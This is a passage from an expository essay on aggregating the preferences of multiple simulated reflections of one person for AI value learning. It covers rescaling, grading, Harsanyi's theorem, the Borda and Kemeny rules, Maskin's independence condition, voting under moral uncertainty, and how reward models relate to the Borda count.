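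This gives a designer more guidance than Okasha thought scientists would have, but only when the runs differ by chance. If Run 3 ends differently because Fred heard the arguments in another order, there may be no true score for the average to estimate. Even when there is one, averaging Run 1's twelve points with Run 3's one point makes sense only if a point represents the same strength of preference in both runs, and we can't establish that from Fred's choices among lotteries within each run.

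## Putting different runs on a common scale

Lotteries cannot show how a point in one run compares with a point in another, so a designer would have to get a common unit from some other source.

### Keeping the unit Fred started with

Different runs of one person are easier to put on a common scale than different people are, because runs that use the same model of Fred all begin with the same preferences. Suppose we score Fred as he is today, giving a cup of coffee 1 point and a day with his sister 20. Every run then starts with the same scores in the same unit. If reflection leaves some of these preferences unchanged, we can express his new feelings about the valley in cups of coffee.

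It is hard to know which preferences have kept their strength. Suppose Fred still values a day with his sister at 20 cups of coffee at the end of Run 1, but at 80 cups at the end of Run 2. In Run 2, he may have come to care four times as much about his sister or a quarter as much about coffee. If we fix coffee at 1 point, all of Run 2's scores are four times as large as if we fix the day with his sister at 20 points. Run 2 then has four times as much influence on the total, although Fred's choices are the same either way.

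Reflection could also multiply all of Fred's preferences by 100, as roystgnr imagined in reply to lukeprog. A day with his sister would still be worth 20 cups of coffee, so measuring in coffee would cancel the increase. This is right if the increase is only a trick to gain influence. But Fred's choices would look the same if reflection had lifted him out of a long apathy and everything now mattered more to him, and then measuring in coffee would erase a real change.

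The designer could ask the simulated Fred how much more he cares than he used to. All the runs remember the same earlier Fred, whereas Ada and Ben have no shared past to compare with. But the answers depend on memory. If the procedure compares each simulated year with the one before, and every comparison overstates the later year by 5%, the unit will be wrong by a factor of about 11 after fifty years. Independent errors of 5% would partly cancel but still leave a typical error of roughly 35%.

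Money is another possible standard. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on how to combine moral theories, proposed setting the value of one dollar equal for every theory. The commenter admitted that this could give pathological answers for theories that don't care about dollars, and suggested using a small share of everything one owns instead. Runs have the same problem. If one run leaves Fred caring a thousandth as much about a dollar as the other runs do, making the dollars equal multiplies all his other scores from that run by a thousand.

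### Grades in words

The designer could ask every run to mark the options on one verbal scale, instead of comparing numbers across runs. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) proposed this for scientific theories in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*. A scientist gives each theory one of five verdicts on each criterion, from "very high" to "insufficient". The verdicts are worth 5 to 1 points, and each theory's total determines its rank.

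The verdicts contain more information than a ranking because scientists can mark all the theories "high" on a criterion, or all of them "insufficient". Gaertner and Wüthrich think scientists can make such judgments because they evaluate theories for a purpose, such as building more efficient combustion engines. This purpose, which Gaertner and Wüthrich call the assessment context, indicates how simple or accurate a theory needs to be. The method meets Arrow's conditions, restated for scores, because each theory's total depends only on its own marks.

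Here is how the runs of the base example might grade the valley's uses.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Total with 10, 4, 2, 1, 0 | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild valley (x) | Very high | Insufficient | High | 10 | 14 | High |
| Farm (y) | High | High | Satisfactory | 11 | 10 | High |
| Town (z) | Insufficient | Satisfactory | Very high | 9 | 12 | Satisfactory |

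The farm comes first with Gaertner and Wüthrich's points, but last if "very high" is worth 10 points and the other verdicts are worth 4, 2, 1 and 0. Boyer-Kassem objects that such points have no meaning beyond what someone stipulates, and that one wrong grade always changes a theory's total.

He prefers Majority Judgment, which the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. It ranks options by their middle grade, so it needs only the order of the grades. If two options have the same middle grade, it compares the grades on either side. The option with the better grades ranks higher. If one option has the better upper grade and the other has the better lower grade, the one whose two grades are closer together ranks higher. The wild valley and the farm both have a middle grade of "high", but the farm's other two grades are closer together,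 so the combined ranking is y, x, z.

Adapting Balinski and Laraki's theorems, Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules based on grades satisfy his conditions for a ranking, including menu independence. To choose among them, he adds a condition that limits the effect of errors. If the combined ranking puts T₁ level with or above T₂, a criterion that grades T₂ above T₁ must not be able to raise T₂'s overall grade or lower T₁'s. No rule satisfies this for every pair of theories. If the condition has to hold only for pairs where, across the criteria, a higher grade for one theory always goes with a lower grade for the other, Majority Judgment is the only one of these rules that satisfies it. This resistance to error is useful for combining runs, since a run that goes wrong and exaggerates its grades has little effect on the middle grade.

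Even with grades, the result can depend on whether we combine runs or people first. In Boyer-Kassem's example, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. Combining each scientist's grades first puts one theory ahead, while combining the grades for each criterion first puts the other ahead. The same could happen with three people and three runs.

All of this assumes that "high" means the same thing in every run. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* uses two imaginary teachers to show what can go wrong when it doesn't. Mr. Easy gives a B for 60%, while Ms. Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%. Jack gets a B from each teacher, and Jill gets a B from Easy and a D from Measly, so Jack seems better. But Jack's marks could be 63% from Easy and 88% from Measly, and Jill's 89% and 64%, which would make her total two points higher.

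Morreau proves that a grading rule can reliably reflect the graders' underlying opinions if they are all known to use the same thresholds. If nothing is known about the thresholds, Arrow's theorem applies again, and under plausible assumptions no rule reliably reflects those opinions.

Runs of Fred fall somewhere between these extremes. They begin with the same vocabulary and standards, but fifty simulated years could change both. A Fred who has studied many ruined valleys might call the farm "high", while a Fred from another run who has the same opinion of it would call it "satisfactory". The designer could tie each grade to an example, such as a nearby national park for "very high", but a run may also change Fred's opinion of the park.

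Fred's grades might also depend on the list of options. If he learned that someone had proposed flooding the valley, he might raise the town's grade from "insufficient" to "satisfactory" by comparison. Majority Judgment would then formally satisfy menu independence, but the combined ranking could still change when an option was added.

Different standards can sometimes be useful. In *Supergrading*, Morreau introduces a way to rank items from grades in different vocabularies, and argues that diverse standards let a group separate more items. For example, suppose two runs rank the options in the same order, but one is lenient, the other is strict, and each can only pass or fail an option. If the lenient run fails only the town and the strict run passes only the wild valley, their grades together give the full ranking of x, y and z, which neither run could express alone.

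Five grades are also too few for a long list. An AI that graded a thousand plans for the valley would give at least 200 of them the same grade in each run.

### Rescaling by range or by variance

Another approach uses no outside standard. The designer rescales each run's scores so that some measure of their spread is the same in every run, and then adds them up. *Range normalization* gives each run's worst option 0 and its best option 10:

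vᵢ(a) = 10 × (uᵢ(a) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where uᵢ(a) is run i's original score for option a, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are its lowest and highest scores. *Variance normalization* makes the standard deviations equal:

vᵢ(a) = (uᵢ(a) − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where mᵢ is run i's average score and sᵢ is its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from mᵢ.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord study these methods for people's utilities and for moral theories. A person unsure which moral theory is true could average the theories' verdicts, weighted by how likely each theory seems, but the verdicts would need a common unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge each method by whether it gives equally likely theories an equal say in decisions.

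They think range normalization fails this test. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one. Under this method, Sophie should therefore not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

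Something similar could happen among runs. Suppose Run 1 scores half of a hundred plans 10 and the other half 0, while Run 2 scores one plan 10, one plan 0 and the rest 5. Both runs have the same range, but Run 1 will decide nearly every comparison between plans it scores differently. The standard deviation is 5 for Run 1 and about 0.7 for Run 2, so variance normalization increases Run 2's influence relative to Run 1's about sevenfold.

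Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument for variance. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by the distance between its scores and the nearest list in which all scores are equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. If distance means the largest gap on any one option, the same argument leads to range normalization. They admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct, and they rely partly on a second argument, based on voting power, which also favors variance in the version of the argument they find most natural.

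Their demand for an equal say is harder to justify for runs. They mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and the same objection applies to runs. If Run 3 ends with Fred almost indifferent about the valley, normalization makes his faint preferences count as much as strong ones. The best justification for normalizing runs is that the designer needs some scale and has no evidence for a better one.

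### How one bad option changes the result

The last section's scores for the base example show another drawback of normalization. Each run's scores already spanned 0 to 10, so range normalization left them unchanged, and the totals ranked the options z, y, x. Now let w be a proposal to flood the valley for a reservoir. Runs 1 and 2 score it 5, while Run 3 scores it as appalling, at −30.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 3 rescaled | Total without w | Total with w |
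|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild valley (x) | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8.25 | 13 | 18.25 |
| Farm (y) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 16 | 23.5 |
| Town (z) | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Reservoir (w) | 5 | 5 | −30 | 0 | | 10 |

Run 3's scores now cover 40 points instead of 10, so rescaling divides every difference between its scores by four. Its preference for the town over the farm shrinks from 10 points to 2.5. The combined ranking becomes y, x, z, w. The reservoir (w) ranks last, but it moves the town (z) from first to third.

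Variance normalization produces the same reversal. Without the reservoir, the totals are −0.57 for the wild valley, 0.05 for the farm and 0.52 for the town. With it, they are 0.28, 1.62 and 0.05, and the reservoir gets −1.95.

Adding the reservoir violates menu independence, and a small change to the example shows that Arrow's condition fails too. Suppose the reservoir was on the list from the start and every run scored it 5. The totals would then rank the options z, y, w, x. Changing only Run 3's score for the reservoir to −30 puts the farm above the town, although no run's ranking of those two has changed.

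Multiplying a run's original scores by a positive number or adding a constant does not change its normalized scores, so a normalized sum uses only cardinal scales that are not comparable between runs. Sen's theorem shows that such a rule must violate one of Arrow's conditions. As *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also notes, any normalization that satisfies the Pareto condition and avoids a dictator violates independence.

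The designer might normalize each decision separately to keep irrelevant options out, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that this can lead to cycles. When only two options are available, each run gives 10 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other, so adding the scores is the same as majority voting, which cycles in the base example.

They therefore prefer to normalize once over all the options a person might ever face, weighting each by how likely it is to arise. For the valley, this means using a fixed master list, which preserves menu independence. But whoever draws up the list also decides whether the farm or the town ranks first, because that depends on whether the reservoir is included.

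Variance normalization even depends on how often the same option appears. If the designer lists eight farms that differ only in fence color, and each run gives all eight the same score, the farms overtake the town in the original example. Range normalization is unaffected, because copies don't change a run's highest or lowest score. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, describes a different worry, that variance normalization can depend on details nobody cares about. Suppose two possible situations differ only in the ink color of a proposal. Variance normalization can give different scales depending on whether the designer counts these as two situations or one, while range normalization gives the same scale either way. Range normalization does best on the formal properties the post compares, although the post calls it the dumbest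 method.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives a general reason to add scores. If the individuals and the group all have preferences among lotteries that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

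For three runs, we can describe a lottery by the list of average scores that the runs give it. If two lotteries have the same list, every run is indifferent between them, so the combined ranking must be too. The combined utility U therefore depends only on the list. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries gives a lottery whose list is the average of their lists. By the axioms, its combined utility is also the average of theirs, and the same holds for any other odds. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, behaves in this way:

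U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + c.

The theorem does not determine the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Requiring the combined ranking to respect only unanimous indifference allows negative weights, which a designer can exclude by also requiring it to respect unanimous strict preferences. With equal weights, the original options rank z, y, x, and tripling Run 1's weight, as before, reverses the order. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 make Run 1 a dictator.

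Range normalization sets each run's weight to 10 divided by the run's range. Adding the reservoir lowered Run 3's weight from 1 to 1/4. Harsanyi's theorem allows this because it applies to one set of scores at a time. Independence also requires the weights to stay the same when the scores change, so the unit cannot depend on the list of options.

The theorem also requires the runs to agree on probabilities, which is another reason to replace their forecasts with a shared one.

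### Scores built from shared features

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume, as in linear social choice, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. They summarize an AI's decisions as a list of numbers, called its impact, with one number per feature. The AI's effect on a person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. This makes it easier to find the behavior that maximizes total welfare, with or without a limit on how much anyone can be harmed.

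Suppose the valley's features are wildlife and food. The wild valley has 3 units of wildlife and no food, while the farm has 1 unit of wildlife and 3 of food. Run 1 weights the features (3, 1) and Run 2 weights them (1, 2). The average weights are (2, 1.5), which give the farm 6.5 and the wild valley 6. If we double Run 1's weights to (6, 2), its preferences among lotteries stay the same, but the average becomes (3.5, 2) and the wild valley scores higher, 10.5 to 9.5. So a shared list of features doesn't give the runs a shared unit. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify a weighted sum and take each person's weight as given.

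Their model does contain one possible unit. It assumes that people choose with some randomness, and that the more often someone picks one option over another, the greater the difference in utility. Someone picks the better option about 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. But people can be consistent without caring much. Fred might pick the same brand of pencil every time and hesitate for weeks over the valley. On this scale, a simulation that always gives the same answer to a question would appear to have infinitely strong preferences.

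Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a rule that needs no common unit, in which the AI follows one person chosen at random. Doubling someone's weights does not change what they would most like the AI to do, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Applied to runs, though, this rule would again let chance decide what happens to the valley.

### Runs that supply only rankings

Rescaling won't help if the rough runs supply only rankings. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney discusses the same difficulty for moral theories, some of which measure how much better one act is than another while others only rank acts. He considers three responses: adding structure to the theories that only rank, removing it from those that measure, and combining theories in stages. He tentatively defends the third as the least bad.

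For runs, the first response would mean inventing scores for the rough runs, and the second is Stegenga's suggestion of converting everything to rankings. A designer could also average the detailed runs into one ranking, combine the rough runs into another, and then combine the two. But the last step combines only two rankings, so if it had to meet Arrow's conditions for three or more options, one group of runs would be the dictator.

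## Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives

Suppose a designer has only rankings to work with and wants to combine them into a complete ranking, with no dictator and no restriction on how the runs can end. Arrow's theorem then leaves IIA as the condition to give up, since dropping weak Pareto helps little. Without IIA, the combined order of the wild valley (x) and the farm (y) can depend on where the runs rank other options. Many familiar rules work this way, and the Borda count is the simplest.

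### The Borda count

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a run ranks below it, then adds up the points from all the runs. With three options, a run's top option gets 2 points, its second 1 and its last 0. Options with higher totals rank higher, so the output can't cycle. If every run ranks x above y, then x gets more points than y from each run, so weak Pareto holds. The rule treats all runs alike, so none is a dictator.

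Here five runs rank the wild valley, the farm, and a second farm on poorer soil (w).

| | Runs 1–3 | Runs 4–5 | Points for x | Points for y | Points for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | x, y, w | y, w, x | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Second profile | x, y, w | y, x, w | 8 | 7 | 0 |

In the first profile, the good farm beats the valley by 7 points to 6. In the second, Runs 4 and 5 now rank a farm on poor soil below no farm, and the valley beats the good farm by 8 to 7. No run has changed how it ranks the valley against the good farm, so the reversal violates IIA.

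Deleting an option can have the same effect. If the poor soil turns out to be unusable and the designer removes w from the first profile and recounts, the valley beats the farm by 3 to 2. Scoring a master list of options once, before any are deleted, avoids this.

The proof of Arrow's theorem fails here because the combined ranking agrees with Runs 4 and 5 on the valley and the farm in the first profile but not in the second, so these runs are not even almost decisive for those two options.

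### The Kemeny rule

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed another rule in 1959. For every possible ranking of the options, it counts the pairs that each run orders differently, then adds these counts across runs. The ranking with the lowest total becomes the combined ranking.

In the first profile above, the ranking x, y, w has 4 disagreements and the next best, y, x, w, has 5, so the valley comes first. Majority voting gives the same ranking. The Kemeny rule always agrees with majority voting when there is no cycle, because ranking each pair as the majority does adds the fewest disagreements.

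When the majorities cycle, the rule overrules some of them. Suppose three runs rank the options x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, x, y, where z is the town. Majorities put x above y by 5 to 2, y above z by 5 to 2, and z above x by 4 to 3. The ranking x, y, z overrules only the narrowest majority and has 8 disagreements, while the next best rankings have 10. In the base example, the three majorities are equally large, so three rankings tie for the fewest disagreements and the designer needs a way to break the tie.

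The rule violates IIA. If the two runs that ended in z, x, y move the farm from last place to first, the majorities no longer cycle, and the combined ranking becomes y, z, x. The valley was above the town and is now below it, although no run has changed its order of those two.

The Kemeny rule still satisfies a weaker condition, which social choice theorists call *local independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If we keep only a group of options that are next to one another in the combined ranking and delete the rest, the rule leaves the group in the same order, apart from ties. This is because rearranging neighboring options affects only the pairs inside the group. If another order of the group had fewer disagreements with the input rankings, using it in the full ranking would reduce the total number of disagreements, but the full ranking already has the fewest possible.

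In the seven-run example the combined ranking is valley, farm, town (x, y, z). Deleting the valley or the town leaves the order of the other two unchanged, but deleting the farm puts the town above the valley. The Borda count fails even the local condition. In the first five-run profile it ranks the farm and the valley in the top two places, and deleting the option below them reverses their order.

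The Kemeny ranking can also serve as an estimate of Fred's true ranking, if he has one. Suppose each pair that a run gets wrong makes that run's ranking two-thirds as likely. This is roughly what happens if a run orders each pair correctly 60% of the time, since 0.4/0.6 is two-thirds. If the errors of different runs are independent, the seven-run profile is 2.25 times as probable under a ranking with 8 disagreements as under one with 10. The Kemeny rule therefore picks the ranking that makes the profile most probable. However, the assumption that all pairs are equally easy to get wrong is doubtful, since a run is more likely to confuse two similar farms than a farm and a town.

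Finding the Kemeny ranking can take a very long time. The number of possible rankings grows fast with the number of options, and nobody knows a method that finds the best one quickly for every profile.

### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin (2024) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that IIA is stronger than its best justification supports. He takes that justification to be the prevention of spoilers, candidates who cannot win but whose presence changes who wins. His example comes from the 2016 Republican primaries.

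| | 40% of voters | 35% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| Middle | Kasich | Trump | Kasich |
| Bottom | Rubio | Rubio | Trump |

If only first-place votes count, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had put Rubio last, Kasich would have won with 60%. A rule that satisfies IIA must order Trump and Kasich the same way in both cases.

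IIA also stops a rule from using any sign of how strong a preference is, and Maskin thinks the position of a third option is such a sign. Suppose a run gives x, y and w the scores 10, 6 and 0 in some order, with every order equally likely. The scores of x and y differ by 10 if w lies between them, by 4 if w comes last, and by 6 if w comes first. With any three different scores assigned this way, the expected difference between x and y is larger when w lies between them.

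Maskin therefore proposes *modified independence*. If every run keeps its order of x and y from one profile to another, and keeps the same number of options between them, the combined order of x and y must also stay the same. In the five-run example, Runs 4 and 5 rank one option between the farm and the valley in the first profile and none in the second, so modified independence allows the combined order to change. It still prevents the spoiler in the primary, because Rubio's supporters never rank Rubio between Kasich and Trump.

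Modified independence and unrestricted domain are two of the conditions in Maskin's theorem. The others are:

- May's three conditions for majority voting, extended to longer lists: *anonymity*, *neutrality* (the rule treats all options alike) and *positive responsiveness* (switching a run towards x never hurts x and breaks a tie in its favor).
- *Ranking consistency*, which says that if the rule gives several separate groups of runs the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of that ranking is also at the top for all the groups together.
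- *Continuity*, which says that as the shares of runs change gradually, the combined order of two options cannot reverse without passing through a tie.

The Borda count is the only rule that meets all these conditions. Maskin points out that nearly every rule in use meets all of them except modified independence, so that condition is the main one separating the Borda count from other rules.

The Kemeny rule fails modified independence in the seven-run example. The two runs that moved the farm from last to first ranked nothing between the valley and the town before or after the move, yet the combined order of the valley and the town reversed. The Borda count keeps the valley ahead both times, first by 8 points to 6 and then by 6 to 4.

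A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose the only possible rankings are the three in the base example, and a third of the runs have each one. Suppose also that the rule puts x above y. If we rename x as y, y as z and z as x, then by neutrality the rule must put y above z in the renamed profile. Renaming leaves the same three rankings in the same proportions, so by anonymity the rule must also put y above z in the original profile. Renaming again puts z above x, which completes a cycle. The same argument rules out y above x, so x and y must tie.

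The valley (x) is directly above the farm (y) in both x, y, z and z, x, y, so modified independence lets runs move between these two rankings without affecting the tie. This means x and y tie whenever exactly two-thirds of the runs hold one of these two rankings. By positive responsiveness, x ranks above y when the share is larger and below y when it is smaller. This is the Borda count, because each run with one of these two rankings puts x one place above y, while each of the others ranks y, z, x and puts y two places above x.

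Maskin notes that the conditions together imply a comparison of preference strength between voters, though none of them includes one explicitly. Under this comparison, one voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who rank y one place above x.

If every run produces one of these three rankings, the Borda count satisfies Arrow's IIA, because a run's order of two options determines how many places apart they are. A designer who rotates the order in which Fred hears the arguments might get these rankings, but if the starting points were equally common, all three options would tie.

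Maskin proves the theorem for a continuum of voters whose rankings have no ties, and he lists the case of finitely many voters as an open question. If a designer has a hundred runs, the Borda count still meets these conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only rule that does.

### Whether rank gaps measure strength in a run

Maskin's argument shows that an option ranked between two others suggests a larger difference between those two. The Borda count relies on the stronger assumption that every step down a ranking represents the same difference. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the run's scores are spread.

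If a run's scores for three options are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, the best score averages 7.5, the middle one 5 and the worst 2.5. The steps are equal, so 2, 1 and 0 are suitable points. If most plans are mediocre and a few are excellent, the top step is larger. For example, if the scores follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the average step from first to second is twice the average step from second to third. Points of 3, 1 and 0 would suit those scores better.

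The assumption that any option is equally likely to have any score is also doubtful when the designer knows the options. In the first profile, Runs 4 and 5 rank the poorer farm between the good farm and the valley, and the Borda count treats this as a sign that they strongly prefer the good farm to the valley. But the two farms are nearly the same, so any run that prefers the good farm to the valley by more than the difference in soil is worth will rank both farms above the valley. Maskin defends the assumption for rules that people choose before they know which options will come up. Like the case for neutrality, that defense is stronger for a rule that an AI reuses than for a single decision about a valley.

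A designer could test the assumption on detailed runs by offering lotteries to the simulated Freds and comparing the resulting scores with the rankings. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book on what to do when unsure which moral theory is true, gives an example in which rankings hide most of the relevant information. Replacing the moral theories in that example with runs gives the following scores.

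| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Option B | 9 | 90 | 2 |
| Option C | 0 | 100 | 2 |

The Borda count ties all three options, even though B scores almost as high as the top option in both runs. If we rescale each run's scores to a range of 0 to 10, B gets a total of 18 and the others get 10 each. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the Borda count only for theories that rank acts without measuring how much better one is than another.

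For rough runs that supply only rankings, the designer could give each rank the average score at that rank in the detailed runs. The rule would still violate IIA, but its points would come from evidence about Fred.

### Voting between moral theories

MacAskill and colleagues treat each moral theory as a voter, weighted by how likely the person making the decision thinks the theory is to be true. They think Kant's theory, for instance, ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone, but doesn't determine how much worse each is.

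In one of their cases, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She can convict him (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit him (C). She gives 35% credence to a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options A, B, C, 34% to common-sense morality, which ranks them B, C, A, and 31% to a theory of duties that ranks them C, B, A. If she followed her most probable theory, she would convict, which the other two rank last. The weighted Borda count gives A 70 points, B 134 and C 96, so she should order the retrial.

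Majority voting would also choose the retrial, so this case doesn't favor the Borda count over rules based on majorities. MacAskill and colleagues rely on a different requirement, *updating consistency*, under which A should stay above B if the person becomes more confident in a theory that prefers A to B.

They show how a majority-based rule can fail this. The Simpson–Kramer method ranks options by the size of their worst defeat in a pairwise vote. In their example, a military commander chooses among four plans and divides her credence among five theories, and the method picks plan D. She then hears new arguments for a theory that ranks the plans C, D, B, A, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now picks B, although that theory ranks D above B.

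The economist Hervé Moulin proved that, with four or more options, this happens to every rule that picks the option that beats each of the others by a majority whenever one exists. The Kemeny rule is one of these. For a designer, a rise in credence corresponds to a larger share of runs ending in a particular ranking. Extra runs that rank D above B could change the result from D to B, a strange property for a method of estimating Fred's values.

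Rules that give points for each position, like the Borda count, avoid this problem. To choose among them, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called *cancellation*, which says that all the options tie if the person thinks each order is equally likely for every pair. H. Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule of this kind that satisfies cancellation.

Cancellation is open to doubt. If half of Fred's runs rank the options x, y, z and the other half z, y, x, the condition requires a three-way tie, but a cautious designer might prefer y, the farm, because no run ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who is neutral about risk when theories measure how much better one option is than another should be neutral here too. A designer who wanted to avoid very bad outcomes could reject this, but would need to know how bad the last-ranked options are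 by each run's values, which the rankings don't show.

Tarsney's *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019), a reply to MacAskill, raises a more basic objection. He argues that the Borda count implicitly turns theories that only rank options into theories that also measure strength of preference, and so avoids the problem it was meant to solve. A defender can answer that the points merely count victories. MacAskill and colleagues describe the rule as a tournament in which each option meets every other, and an option's score is the sum of its winning and losing margins. This description doesn't refer to strength of preference.

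The answer is not fully convincing, because the rule still lets one theory's two-place gap cancel two other theories' one-place gaps, whatever we call the points. For moral theories Tarsney seems right, since a two-place gap may not measure anything in Kant's theory. The objection is weaker for runs, because a simulated Fred does have strong and weak preferences, which the points estimate, though perhaps poorly.

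### When the designer writes the list

If a rule violates IIA, whoever writes the list of options can influence the result. Suppose that 97 of 100 runs rank the wild valley above the good farm, and that the rankings are combined by the Borda count, which gives one point per place. Now add 32 slightly worse farms, which every run ranks just below the good farm. In each of the 97 runs, the valley is one place above the good farm and gains one point on it. In each of the other 3, the good farm is now 33 places above the valley and gains 33 points on it. The good farm now beats the valley by 99 points to 97.

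This can happen without anyone intending it. A valley can be farmed in many ways, with different crops, fences and barns, but there are few ways to leave it alone. An AI that generated its own list of plans would include far more plans for farms than for wild valleys, and the Borda count would favor the farms.

The Kemeny rule is safe in this case. The valley beats every farm by 97 to 3, so there is no cycle and the rule ranks the valley first. For combining runs, this safety seems more important than the rule's failure to satisfy updating consistency, because the designer can fix the number of runs in advance, but the list of plans will change from one decision to the next.

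Fixing the list before the runs begin prevents anyone from adding farms after seeing the results, but whoever wrote the list still influenced the outcome.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a trolley problem in which someone can do nothing, flip a switch or push a man off a bridge. With their example credences, flipping the switch wins under the ordinary Borda count, by 50 points to 40 for doing nothing. If flipping the switch left and flipping it right count as separate options, doing nothing wins 60 to 50. To avoid this, they recommend giving the options weights that add up to 1. An option's score from a theory is then the total weight of the options ranked below it, minus the total weight of those ranked above it. If flipping the switch is split into two options, they share its weight and the scores stay the same.

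This works fully when the copies tie, as the two directions of the switch do, but it only limits the effect of copies that are slightly worse. Suppose the wild valley has a weight of 1/2 and the 33 farms share the other half. The valley leads the good farm by 0.515 in each run that ranks the valley higher, and the farm leads by 1.485 in each run that ranks the farm higher. If 97 runs favor the valley and 3 favor the farm, the valley wins by about 50 to 4.5. If the split is 70 to 30, the farm still wins, by 44.5 to 36.1.

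Someone must also choose the weights. Giving half to the valley treats all farms as one kind of plan, but a designer could just as well divide farms into orchards and pastures and give each kind a third. In the same reply, Tarsney doubted that any natural way to set the weights would keep the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation.

It is also unclear which options should have weight. MacAskill and colleagues prefer, without much confidence, to include only those available in the decision at hand. For normalization, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord preferred to include every option a person might ever face. If the designer counts only available options, a landslide that rules out the town could reverse the order of the valley and the farm. Counting all possible options makes the result depend on plans, most of which nobody will ever consider.

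### How often rules violate independence

Three runs that each rank three options without ties can produce 216 profiles. In 48 of them (22%), the Borda count ties two options even though a majority of runs prefers one to the other, so deleting the third option would break the tie. The Borda count doesn't reverse a majority preference in any of the 216, and reversals like the one in the five-run example need more runs or more options.

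Real elections give a better idea of how often the problem arises. According to *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025), Dougherty and Heckelman's *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions* (2020) examined how often rules such as the Borda count and plurality voting violate IIA. Sana and colleagues also measure how much the ranking changes. They delete one candidate, apply the rule again, and count the swaps of neighbors needed to restore the remaining candidates' old order. They repeat this for every candidate, divide the total number of swaps by the largest number possible, and subtract the result from 1. A rule scores 1 if deleting a candidate never changes the order of the others.

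Researchers applied five rules to the ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections, in which voters rank the candidates. In one Renfrewshire ward with five candidates, the largest possible number of swaps was 30.

| Rule | Score in the Renfrewshire ward | Swaps out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 2 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two candidates | 0.93 | 2 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three candidates | 0.90 | 3 |
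| Plurality (first places only) | 0.80 | 6 |
| Single transferable vote (eliminates candidates in rounds) | 0.73 | 8 |

All five rules put the same candidate first. Across the whole dataset, the Borda count most often had the highest score, both on the main measure and on a second one, which is lower when the ranking overrules a large majority. The results were similar for artificial ballots, which Sana and colleagues generated in sets of 1,000 from a statistical model of voters' choices.

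These figures come from deleting candidates, so they measure menu independence rather than Arrow's own condition, although Sana and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. They also didn't test the Kemeny rule. Many Scottish voters rank only as many candidates as there are seats to fill, whereas each run ranks every option. More importantly, no party in the Renfrewshire ward had more than two candidates, so this election could not test the Borda count at its worst, when a list contains dozens of near-copies.

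### Human feedback as a Borda count

Developers of language models may already be using something close to the Borda count without having chosen it. When they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of pairs of responses, they usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. In this model the chance that someone prefers response a to response b is

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

and r(a) is the score that the reward model gives to a. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance rises towards 100% as a's lead grows.

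Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count in an idealized case where developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any score. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

The proof compares two averages. At the best fit, a small change to r(a) cannot improve the result. This is only possible if the chance of a beating a random rival is the same in the model as among the people:

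Borda score of a = average over rivals b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The right-hand side increases with r(a), so ranking responses by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by r.

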